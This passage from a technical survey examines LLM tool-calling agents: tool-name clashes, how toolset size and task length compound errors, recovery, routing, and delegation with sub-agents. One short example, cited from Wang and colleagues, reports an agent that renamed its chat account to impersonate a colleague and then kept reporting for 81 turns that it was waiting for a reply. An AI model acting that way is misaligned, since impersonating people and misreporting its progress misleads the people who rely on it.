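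The survey found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server, about 6% of the 12,643 tools whose arguments it analyzed. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. The survey also lists tools with different names but similar purposes, including `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch` and `google_search`. Exact duplicates are easier to handle because software can catch them. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same survey, Easterbrook and Payne explain that model providers reject a request that contains two tools with the same name. Applications add prefixes to make the names unique, but the prefixes do not show the planner which search tool suits the task.

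These counts cover the whole catalogue, while a single user connects only a few servers. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, and someone who connects one search product and one calendar may never meet a clash. The risk is concentrated among users who connect several products of the same kind and in the few very large servers. The largest had 256 tools, and each of the next ten had more than 100. The survey did not measure how often these clashes led agents to pick the wrong tool.

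In its talk, Microsoft Research quotes other people's results on performance, including a loss of up to 85% for some models with large toolsets. That figure is the worst case and doesn't show the typical loss. Microsoft Research also mentions OpenAI's advice at the time to keep the number of tools well below 20, and OpenAI's limit of 128 tools per request. OpenAI presented the figure of 20 as a soft suggestion and told developers to test different numbers themselves.

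The survey also measured the size of tool results, which add to the length of the context. Half of the tools that the program called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer. Sixteen returned more than 128,000, and one averaged 557,766, more than five times the length of all 200 of the office assistant's definitions. If a long context makes choices worse, a single tool that returns very long results can do more damage than a hundred extra entries on the list. Microsoft Research cites a loss of up to 91% from overly long results in one study.

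Tools can interfere with each other even when the planner never picks a wrong one. Microsoft Research gives the example of an agent that can reach GitHub through a web browser, typed commands or an MCP server. Each route works. But if the agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and later commands act on the wrong version. Each of these choices would count as correct when measuring selection accuracy. Offering one route instead of three would prevent the mistake, so there is a case for removing overlapping tools even when a planner can tell them apart.

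### When more tools help

A longer list can also improve results, because a planner cannot use a tool it does not have. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. Such agents normally have 11 basic actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The researchers added 158 tools for seven applications and let the agent choose between a tool and a screen action at every step. In the standard setup, a filter showed only the tools relevant to the application in use. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, they also tried removing the filter and shuffling the tool order.

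| What Gemini-2.5-Pro could use | All 361 tasks | 250 tasks where a tool saves effort | 111 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen actions only | 7.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Screen actions and filtered tools | 20.5% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| The same, with the tools in random order | 22.7% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Screen actions and all 158 tools | 15.5% | 18.0% | 9.9% |

The success rates are for a limit of 15 steps per task. Removing the filter lowered the overall success rate by five points. The entire drop came from tasks where a tool saves effort, and the agent completed fewer of those tasks with a tool. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the context, but their experiment cannot confirm this because the unfiltered list also had more options and more tools for the wrong applications.

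Shuffling the tool list, with nothing else changed, raised success from 9.9% to 18.0% on the tasks where tools save no effort. That is about nine tasks out of 111, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. Removing the filter reduced the number of successful tasks by about 18 out of 361. This loss is probably real, because tool order made almost no difference on the tasks where it occurred, but the result comes from one model.

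Even the unfiltered list did far better than no tools. In Lu and colleagues' tests of scientific functions, accuracy was also higher with the largest library than with no functions in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and search method. The benefit varies between models. OpenAI's o3 went from 8.3% to 20.4% on the desktop tasks when it received the filtered tools, while Qwen2.5-VL, with a limit of 50 steps, gained less than a percentage point and needed more steps per task.

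Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 5 points lower with too many tools than with a well-chosen list, and 13 points lower with no tools. A filter that hides the one tool a task needs can therefore hurt performance more than a long list does.

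## How errors accumulate over a sequence of calls

The third premise in the argument for hierarchy is that errors in single choices accumulate over a sequence of calls. This depends on the length of the task rather than the number of tools, so it could hold for a planner with only five tools. A short calculation illustrates the basic idea, but in experiments real planners depart from it in several ways.

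### The simple model

Step accuracy is the share of single steps that a planner gets fully right, with the right tool, the right arguments and a correct reading of the result. Suppose that step accuracy is the same number $p$ at every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that any error ruins the task. A task of $T$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^T.$$

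Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can finish at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

If the office assistant gets 97% of its calls right, it completes the 12-call contract-renewal task 69% of the time.

| Step accuracy | Success over 12 calls | Calls at which success falls to 50% |
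|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 14 |
| 0.97 | 69% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a planner can complete. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that small gains in one-step accuracy, such as from 99% to 99.5%, can make much longer tasks possible.

The average number of errors grows linearly with the number of calls, while the chance of making none falls exponentially. With a 0.97 chance of success per call, the office assistant makes an average of 0.36 errors in 12 calls and 0.72 in 24. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar linear result for sequences of MCP calls in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They measure how far an agent's information has drifted from the facts and show that this distortion grows in proportion to the number of calls. A research summary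 with one wrong detail may still be useful, but a renewal meeting with the wrong customer is not.

### Adding recovery

The planner reads each result before it makes the next call, so it has a chance to notice a mistake. If it catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

$$\left[p + (1-p)\,r\right]^T.$$

If the office assistant repairs half of its errors, its effective step accuracy rises from 0.97 to 0.985, and its success rate over 12 calls rises from 69% to 83%. It would have to repair 86% of its errors to reach a 95% success rate. The formula leaves out the extra calls that repairs take, which can also go wrong.

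Agents recover from some errors. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models as correct, neutral or wrong. On τ²-Bench, a test based on customer-service conversations, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8% were wrong. That is about one wrong step per successful run. Under the simple model, a successful run has none. The count includes harmless errors as well as repaired ones, and the labelers also marked later steps as wrong if they depended on an earlier mistake.

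Models are much worse at finding errors without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to repair their own errors with no feedback. GPT-3.5, the weakest, repaired 26.8% of its errors. The strongest repaired only 16.7%, even though it was initially right more often (94% against 66%). The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. If the office assistant repaired 16.7% of its errors, its success rate would rise only from 69% to 74%.

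A planner usually gets some feedback from its tool calls, but not about every error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates calls that fail with an error message from calls that run but do the wrong thing. If the office assistant writes a date in the wrong format, the calendar will probably reject the call. If it passes another customer's identifier, the database will return a valid record for the wrong company. The recovery rate $r$ therefore averages over errors that are easy to notice and errors that are nearly impossible to notice.

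Agents often ignore evidence of earlier errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents repair their errors overall.

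*PruneTIR* (2026) reports that when models fix a faulty tool call, they mostly do so within a few turns. Otherwise, they tend to keep trying until they reach the turn limit. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compared how many calls agents made when tools were unreliable, and found that the effective agents recovered by using new observations to revise their reasoning, not merely by making more calls.

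Another option is to start the whole task again. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives the chance of success within $K$ attempts as

$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate of the first attempt and $p_1$ that of each later one. The later rate is lower if the remains of a failed attempt stay in the context and mislead the model. Suppose they reduce the office assistant's step accuracy from 0.97 to 0.93. A second attempt then raises success from 69% to 82%, compared with 91% from a clean start. Both figures assume that the planner knows the first attempt failed and can undo its effects, which is impossible once it has sent an email to the wrong customer.

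### Step accuracy changes along the task

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each ran the task 100 times and had to answer without reasoning first.

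All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate had been constant, it would have had to be about 4.5% per turn, far higher than it was at the start. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

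Later turns could be harder because the context is longer or because the model has already made mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

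Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most current planners reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for the models in the main experiment. Keeping a running total is also much simpler than tool calling, and Sinha and colleagues note that it leaves out the errors that come with many possible actions.

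They also tried two remedies. Asking the models to recheck their totals at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma3 only the most recent turns worked much better. This suits a running total, where the latest answer contains everything needed for the next step, but an office assistant that saw only its last three results would no longer have the contract terms when it filled in the agenda at the eighth call.

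To study more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. The figures are rough because an agent can also repeat itself for other reasons, such as failing to find a better approach.

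A newer experiment shows that a step can become harder merely because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, 100 chains of small calculations in which each result feeds the next. Each chain had a 48-step version and a 24-step version that was exactly its first half, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. If errors were spread evenly over those steps, the error rate per step was about 0.6% in the short task and 1.4% in the long one.

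In a follow-up, Zhao tested the effects of input length and amount of work separately. Doubling the length of the number lists in the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, even when the model still had to compute only 24 values. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered it by about one more point. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task, and longer lists explained about half of that drop. The parallel with tool lists is loose, because Zhao's task required finding numbers by their position in a list, while a planner picks tools by their descriptions.

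Noorain and colleagues measured the effect on actual tool calls. Each task was a chain of one to eight calls, and the next tool depended on whether the last value was odd or even. They scored every call twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own history, errors included. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the share of correct calls that the simple model predicts from the accuracy in the second column.

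| Calls in the chain | Accuracy after a correct history | Accuracy after its own history | Simple model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 60% | 37% | 33% |
| 6 | 57% | 18% | 21% |
| 8 | 54% | 17% | 15% |

The prediction comes close at every length, but it assumes that models do not recover from errors, and the test's scoring could not show recovery. Once a model had called a wrong tool, the correct values depended on constants it never saw, and none of the 580 calls that followed an error was scored as a recovery. When Noorain and colleagues instead gave credit for continuing correctly from whatever value the model held, accuracy after an error was only 15% lower than on an error-free path for Llama-3.1-8B, and 32% lower for another small model. Most of the lost accuracy came from the wrong value being passed from call to call, and a smaller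 part came from the model making more new mistakes.

Stronger models made almost no errors on these tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 calls. A chain of eight calls with an easy rule is too short to show how errors accumulate in a model this accurate.

### Errors that cluster

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful baseline, or "null model", but argue that real outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophic. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confusion and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was.

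Wang and colleagues describe a run of this sort in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

A planner with a small, fixed chance of derailing at each step would finish some runs perfectly and wreck others, so a split between fine and catastrophic outcomes does not by itself refute the simple model. Better evidence against the model comes from signs that failure is more likely at some steps than at others. Chen and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which runs showed measurable strain before failing.

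Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors were concentrated on a few steps. They gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and had them solve it. They requested each move separately and showed the model only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not build up in its context. On larger boards, the error rate was near zero for most moves but above 50% for a few. The hard moves differed from model to model.

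Taking a majority vote over several answers does not help with moves that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. If a model's errors are independent and it is wrong 3% of the time, a majority of three answers is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If it is wrong 60% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. On the puzzle with 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini never succeeded with single answers but succeeded in 16% of runs with voting.

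Because the model saw only the current position, it also could not notice a bad move later, which Pushkin and Abbé call a "no-recovery bottleneck". Their method asks for several answers to each move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model plays out the next eight moves from the current and previous positions, and the method combines the results by vote. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with 12 pieces a side and 76% with 13, although the larger puzzle takes 195 moves. If accuracy per move were constant, the success rate could not be higher on the longer task. The puzzles involved no tools, and a flat planner normally keeps its history, but the same bottleneck could affect any design that passes a sub-agent only a short instruction.

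Errors concentrated in one call need a different fix from errors spread evenly, even when average step accuracy is the same. If 11 of the office assistant's 12 calls always succeed and the one that creates the meeting succeeds 64% of the time, step accuracy still averages 0.97. The task succeeds 64% of the time, close to the 69% from evenly spread errors, but a developer could fix most of the problem by improving one tool.

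Difficulty also varies between tasks, so the simple model underestimates success rates on long ones. Suppose step accuracy is 0.99 on half of all tasks and 0.95 on the other half. Over 50 calls, 34% of tasks succeed, compared with 22% if step accuracy were 0.97 on every task.

Data on how long a task AI agents can complete show signs of this variation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute that a person would need for the task. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time would be about three times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, reported 50% lengths that were four to six times the 80% lengths.

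Ord, who had proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, concluded in 2026 that they "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the rate falls. A gap of four times or more, on the type of curve METR fits, could also arise if each task had its own constant failure rate, or if the rate rose during each task. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to check the same steps in shorter and longer versions of a task, as Zhao did.

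### Context lost between servers

Many real tasks involve more than one product. *ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies such tasks with a test built from 2,375 tools on 491 MCP servers. It compares the tools a system selected with the tools the task needs, using F1, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools. The best system tested, GPT-4.1 with a tool-search step called ToolShed, scored 83% on tasks within one server and 55% on tasks that used several.

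Dong and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that agents often lost track of earlier results or the user's conditions when they moved to another server, and their later tool choices strayed from the request. They do not report how many attempts failed this way, and the tasks across servers were also longer, averaging 3.8 calls against 2.9, so the gap between the two scores does not measure the effect of changing servers.

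With ToolShed and the same 4-billion-parameter model throughout, F1 fell from 70.2% on two-step tasks to 43.1% on seven-step tasks. F1 gives partial credit, so it should stay about level if each tool choice is equally reliable at every length. Either the individual choices became worse in longer tasks, or the search step missed more of the tools those tasks needed. Dong and colleagues simulated the tools' outputs instead of running the tools, so their scores don't include errors in reading real results.

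The office assistant switches products three times. It gets the contract's expiry date from the customer database and needs it for the calendar two calls later. In a flat design, the date is still in the planner's context at that point, so a failure to carry it over means that the planner had the date but did not use it.

### Which errors depend on the size of the toolset

A larger toolset can increase some errors without affecting others. The main kinds would look like this in the contract-renewal task:

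| Kind of error | Example | Effect of a larger toolset |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Creates the meeting in the wrong one of two calendars | Direct, especially if the added tools resemble the right one |
| Arguments | Opens the right kind of record for the wrong customer | Small |
| Order | Creates the meeting before reading the expiry date | Indirect, since more tools offer more ways to act too early |
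| Reading of results | Takes the signing date for the expiry date | None directly, but long definitions and results share the same context |

In the ToolACE test, a longer tool list mainly affected the choice of tool. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reproduces a list of seven recurring errors, and only one of them, inventing function names, is a failure to pick from the available tools. The other six are too few calls, repeated calls, badly formatted output, and wrong argument names, types or values. The review also notes that models choose functions well in single requests but do much worse when they must keep track of information over several turns.

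The type and timing of errors vary with the task. In *AgentProcessBench*, many first errors on question-answering tasks came at the first step, often from malformed calls or a poor search strategy. On the customer-service test, first errors tended to come later, when agents broke company policy or misunderstood a new request. Neither pattern suggests that an overly long tool list caused the errors.

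A test's design can also determine the mix of error types. All 389 errors that Noorain and colleagues recorded after a correct history were wrong choices of tool, because the only argument was a number the model had to copy. In Ghoshal and colleagues' test with 1,138 tools, wrong arguments caused most of GPT-5's failures.

### Small losses per choice, large losses per task

If a longer list makes each choice slightly worse, the loss compounds over the task. Let $c$ be the selection accuracy and $q$ the chance that the rest of the step goes right, including the arguments, the order and the reading of the result. Then $p = c \times q$, and the task succeeds with probability

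$$p^T = c^T \times q^T.$$

Suppose that $q$ is 0.99 whatever the size of the toolset.

| Selection accuracy | Step accuracy | Success over 12 calls | Success over 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.990 | 89% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 79% | 37% |
| 0.98 | 0.970 | 70% | 22% |

A drop in selection accuracy from 0.99 to 0.98 is too small for most benchmarks to detect, yet it lowers the success rate of a 12-call sequence by nine points and that of a 50-call sequence by 15. If the planner repaired half of its wrong tool choices, the same drop would lower the 12-call success rate by about five points.

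The second and third premises therefore support each other, but each also limits how much the other matters. If models choose as well from 200 tools as from 20, then $c$ is the same for both and a longer task gives no reason to shorten the list. If the task takes one call, a one-point loss in accuracy does not accumulate.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the size of $c$ in practice, because benchmark requests are often harder or more ambiguous than the steps of an ordinary task. If GPT-5's scores in the ToolACE test were its accuracies per call, it would complete a 12-call task only 2.3% of the time with 536 tools and 0.9% with 1,036.

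The formula also applies the loss to every call, which probably overstates the total effect. Many wrong choices happen because tools are similar, and only some of a task's calls use a tool that closely resembles another on the list. If the office assistant gained a second calendar product, three of its 12 calls would have a near-identical alternative. A planner that chose correctly 98% of the time on those three calls and always on the other nine would complete the task 83% of the time, a loss of about five points, compared with 19 in the table.

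No experiment described so far varies task length and toolset size separately with hundreds of tools. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) comes closest. It generates chains of functions of a chosen depth and adds up to 20 irrelevant functions, a tenth as many as the office assistant has. According to Noorain and colleagues, it found that even capable models carried outdated values forward from earlier calls as the chains lengthened. A shorter tool list would not prevent this error, because the error is in how the models use results.

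## When a hierarchy can reduce errors

Every hierarchy adds something that can go wrong, such as an extra choice of category or a summary that leaves out a detail. The fourth premise in the argument for hierarchy is that the design prevents more errors than these additions cause. Whether it does depends on a few probabilities. In a flat design, the office assistant gets 97% of its calls right and completes its 12-call task 69% of the time. All the accuracy figures for the assistant are illustrative assumptions.

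### Routing turns one choice into two

With tool routing, a planner picks one of $G$ groups and then one tool from that group. If $N$ tools are split into equal groups, the planner reads $G + N/G$ options to choose a tool, which is smallest when $G = \sqrt{N}$. For 200 tools, the minimum is about 28 options, with 14 groups of about 14 tools. The assistant has ten products with 20 tools each, so its planner reads 30 options. Breaking up these natural groups to reach the minimum would save only about two options.

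Let $g$ be the chance that the planner picks the right group, $w$ the chance that it then picks the right tool within that group, and $c$ its selection accuracy with the full list. Routing before every call improves the choice of tool only if

$$g \times w > c.$$

Suppose that all of the assistant's errors are wrong choices of tool, so that $c$ is 0.97.

| Design | Group accuracy | Accuracy within the group | Both right | Success over 12 calls |
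|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | 0.97 (full list) | 0.970 | 69% |
| Routing, more accurate | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 79% |
| Routing, less accurate | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 65% |

In the last row, the planner is more accurate at each stage than with the full list, but less accurate overall because it must choose correctly at both stages.

Routing also doesn't prevent errors other than choosing the wrong tool. If a third of the assistant's errors were wrong tool choices, a perfect router would raise its success rate to only 78%.

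The condition is easier to meet if the planner does not route before every call. Once it has loaded the calendar tools, it can make all three calendar calls without choosing the group again. The office task then needs four group choices, and the success rate is $g^4 \times w^{12}$. With the lower accuracy figures from the table, that gives 77% instead of 65%, and the break-even group accuracy falls from 98.5% to 95.5%. But if the earlier definitions stay in the context, the planner has 80 tools to choose from by the fourth product, and its accuracy within a group may fall.

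Choosing a wrong group can do more damage than choosing a wrong tool, because the planner can then no longer choose the right tool. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), a model that first chose among groups of tools found the right group 83% of the time. The loss is smaller if the planner can go back and choose another group. A planner that needs to find a room but has only email tools will probably notice that none of them fit. If the assistant caught and corrected half of its wrong groups, the less accurate router would reach 74% even when it routed before every call.

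How a developer groups the tools determines whether the planner faces the hard choice when it picks a group or when it picks a tool. Suppose the assistant gains a second calendar product. If each calendar has its own group, the planner has to choose between the groups from their names alone. If both calendars share a group, picking the group is easy, but the planner still has to tell the two `create_event` tools apart. Li found that two-stage selection recovered much of the lost accuracy in libraries of 60 or more skills, and concluded that the first choice should be between clearly distinct groups.

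Routing helps little when a model already chooses well from the full list of tools. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which the flat version was already close to perfect. With routing, the model always found the right tool once it had the right family of tools, so its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong family.

*EvoDS* (2026), which describes a data-science agent with a manager and sub-agents, presents a mathematical argument that choosing in two stages is safer. It assumes that a model scores every tool and picks the highest score, where each score is the tool's true usefulness plus random noise. The chance of a wrong choice is then at most

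$$(N-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in usefulness between the best tool and the runner-up, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Each wrong tool adds one more chance of outscoring the right one. For the office assistant, two stages replace 199 rival tools with nine rival groups and 19 rival tools. With equal gaps and noise, that makes the limit about seven times lower.

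The theorem compares upper limits on errors, so a design with a lower limit can still make more errors. The larger problem is that the theorem defines a group's usefulness as that of its best tool, and assumes the manager can judge this about as precisely as it would judge a single tool. A manager that sees only the word "calendar" has to guess whether the tools inside can reserve a room. Developers therefore need to test how accurately the manager chooses groups.

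### Delegation moves the errors

With one sub-agent per product, the office assistant's planner makes four decisions, each of which needs a hand-off, and the sub-agents make the 12 calls. Let $d$ be the chance that a planner's decision is right, $h$ the chance that a hand-off works, and $i$ the chance that a sub-agent gets a call right. The task succeeds with probability

$$d^4 \times h^4 \times i^{12}.$$

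If $d$ and $i$ are 0.99 and $h$ is 0.97, the assistant succeeds 75% of the time, six percentage points more than with the flat design. The flat design does better when hand-off reliability is below about 95%.

This gain depends entirely on the sub-agents having a lower error rate per call than the flat planner, 1% instead of 3%. If their error rate were also 3%, success would fall to 59%, and perfect hand-offs would raise it only to 67%. Splitting up the work just moves errors from the planner to the sub-agents unless the design also prevents or catches them. A sub-agent may choose better from 20 tools than from 200, or work better in a context free of old results and mistakes. A check on its summary may also catch errors before they spread.

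The number of calls each sub-agent makes also matters, because every hand-off can introduce an error. The next table varies this number and keeps the same three probabilities.

| Calls per hand-off | Hand-offs | Success over 12 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 55% |
| 2 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 4 | 3 | 78% |
| 6 | 2 | 82% |

Using a sub-agent for every call does much worse than the flat design's 69%, and handing off two calls at a time roughly matches it. Handing off more calls at a time looks better still, but only because the table fixes the sub-agents' accuracy at 99%. A sub-agent that made all 12 calls would need the tools for all four products and collect all 12 results, so it would have most of the flat planner's problems.

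Error recovery can reverse the ranking of the two designs. If the flat planner repairs half of its errors, its success rate rises to 83%. If the delegating planner and its sub-agents also repair half of theirs but never notice a bad hand-off, the delegated design reaches 82%. Hand-off errors may well be harder to notice than other errors, because the planner never sees the results that would reveal them.

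### Checking a hand-off

A check at the boundary between planner and sub-agent can make hand-offs more reliable. Suppose the check catches half of the bad hand-offs and never rejects a good one, and that a second attempt works 97% of the time. The hand-off failure rate then falls from 3% to about 1.5%, and the office assistant's success rate rises from 75% to 80%.

The errors a check can catch depend on the information it has access to. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split a planner's risk of failure into the risk that would remain even if the planner made the best possible use of its information, and the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the extra risk, while going back to the original records can reduce the first part.

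If a database sub-agent leaves a contract's expiry date out of its summary, the planner has to ask the sub-agent again to get it. A summary that omits the date but includes the fact that the contract expires would at least prompt the planner to ask. Ao and colleagues show that equally short and accurate reports can leave very different amounts of work for the planner, so a short summary should be judged by the decisions the planner can make from it.

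*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found in controlled tasks that models sometimes failed to use messages that contained everything they needed. The hand-off reliability $h$ depends on both whether a summary is complete and whether the model uses it, and longer summaries address only completeness.

### When a fresh context is worth the hand-off

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why delegation has no automatic advantage. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ a summary of that context. Since the summary comes from the context, a result called the data processing inequality gives

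$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material behind it, so a planner that used its full context perfectly would do at least as well as one that relied on summaries.

Real models do not use long contexts perfectly. Tran and Kiela note that the inequality does not determine whether a good summary is better than a full context that a model uses badly. According to *PACE* (2026), the single agent's advantage depends on both designs having the same total reasoning budget and on the single agent reasoning as well in a long context as in a short one. A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context can therefore help when the single agent reasons worse in a long context.

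*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out how badly a single agent that keeps its whole history has to fail before a relay of agents does better. Each agent in the relay does some steps, writes a note and passes it to the next. The "attention tax" is the single agent's extra chance of error from a longer context, and the "handoff tax" is the relay's extra chance of error each time a note loses information. Both are expressed as $-\ln(\text{success probability})$, so that losses from successive steps add up.

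Suppose that the loss per step rises by $\lambda$ for each token of context, each step adds $k$ tokens, a note has $s$ tokens, and a hand-off costs $\tau$. A relay in which every agent does one step then beats the single agent once the task has more than

$$\frac{2(\tau + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

steps. With their illustrative values ($\lambda$ = 0.000005, $k$ = 400, $s$ = 300 and $\tau$ = 0.02), the relay wins from 22 steps. Agents that do several steps each pay for fewer hand-offs, and the best number is about $\sqrt{2\tau/(\lambda k)}$, or four to five. With these values, a 12-step task is too short for one-step agents but long enough for agents that do four steps each. If context length has no effect, $\lambda$ is zero and the single agent always does at least as well.

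Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight LLM, on accounts in which each transaction changes a running balance. Some transactions cancel earlier ones that they identify only by number, so the agent has to remember their amounts. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% in contexts under 2,000 tokens to 71% in contexts above 36,000. The relay handed over after every five transactions.

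| Transactions | Single agent, final balance right | Relay, final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen calculated from the measured error rates and hand-off losses that the relay should outperform the single agent from about 10 transactions, and at all three task lengths they tested. They did not test shorter tasks, where the single agent should do better, so the experiment supports only the part of the prediction about longer tasks. They also chose their analysis after the runs were complete, and the estimated hand-off loss is so uncertain that it could be zero.

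An earlier trial with the same model suggests that a clean context helps more with following format instructions than with arithmetic. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. Wrong answers stayed at about 6%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%.

The relay also has no planner above it, unlike the sub-agents of a tool-calling planner, so it involves no delegation decisions. Both systems start with instructions of the same length, whereas each of the office assistant's sub-agents would start with 20 tool definitions instead of 200. If long lists of definitions cause errors, delegation could reduce errors on shorter tasks than this model predicts.

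### Multi-step actions in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, studied this trade-off long before language models called tools. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework. An option is a multi-step action with three parts: the situations in which it can start, the rule for choosing each step, and the chance of stopping in each situation. For a robot, "go to the door" could be an option made up of many small movements, which the program selects as a single action.

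Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, worked out when options help a program learn. They measure its regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible behavior would have earned and the reward the program earned while learning. Suppose that it has chosen $n$ options, which took $T_n$ single steps in total. Its regret is

$$\underbrace{\Delta_O(n)}_{\text{learning to use the options}} + \underbrace{T_n\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)}_{\text{plans the options cannot express}}.$$

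Here $\rho^*$ is the average reward per step of the best behavior using single actions, and $\rho^*_O$ is the best average that the options allow. The first part can shrink because a program that uses options makes fewer decisions in the same number of steps. The second part grows with every step if the options rule out the best behavior, however much the program learns.

Making fewer decisions does not always reduce regret. Fruit and Lazaric tested a program that had to reach a target on a square grid. Each option moved it up to $m$ squares in one direction and could stop at any square along the way. As $m$ grew, regret fell at first, then rose, and eventually exceeded the regret of learning with single moves. The best $m$ was roughly the square root of the grid's width.

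They also considered options that always moved exactly $m$ squares. The best routes were still available, but getting to a neighboring square could take a long detour, and their sufficient condition for an improvement failed for every $m$. An option therefore has to be able to stop early, and so does a sub-agent, for example when it learns that the customer has cancelled.

*An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) extended the analysis to tasks of fixed length. Longer options mean fewer decisions per task, which lowers the paper's upper limit on regret. They do not remove the loss from plans that the options cannot express.

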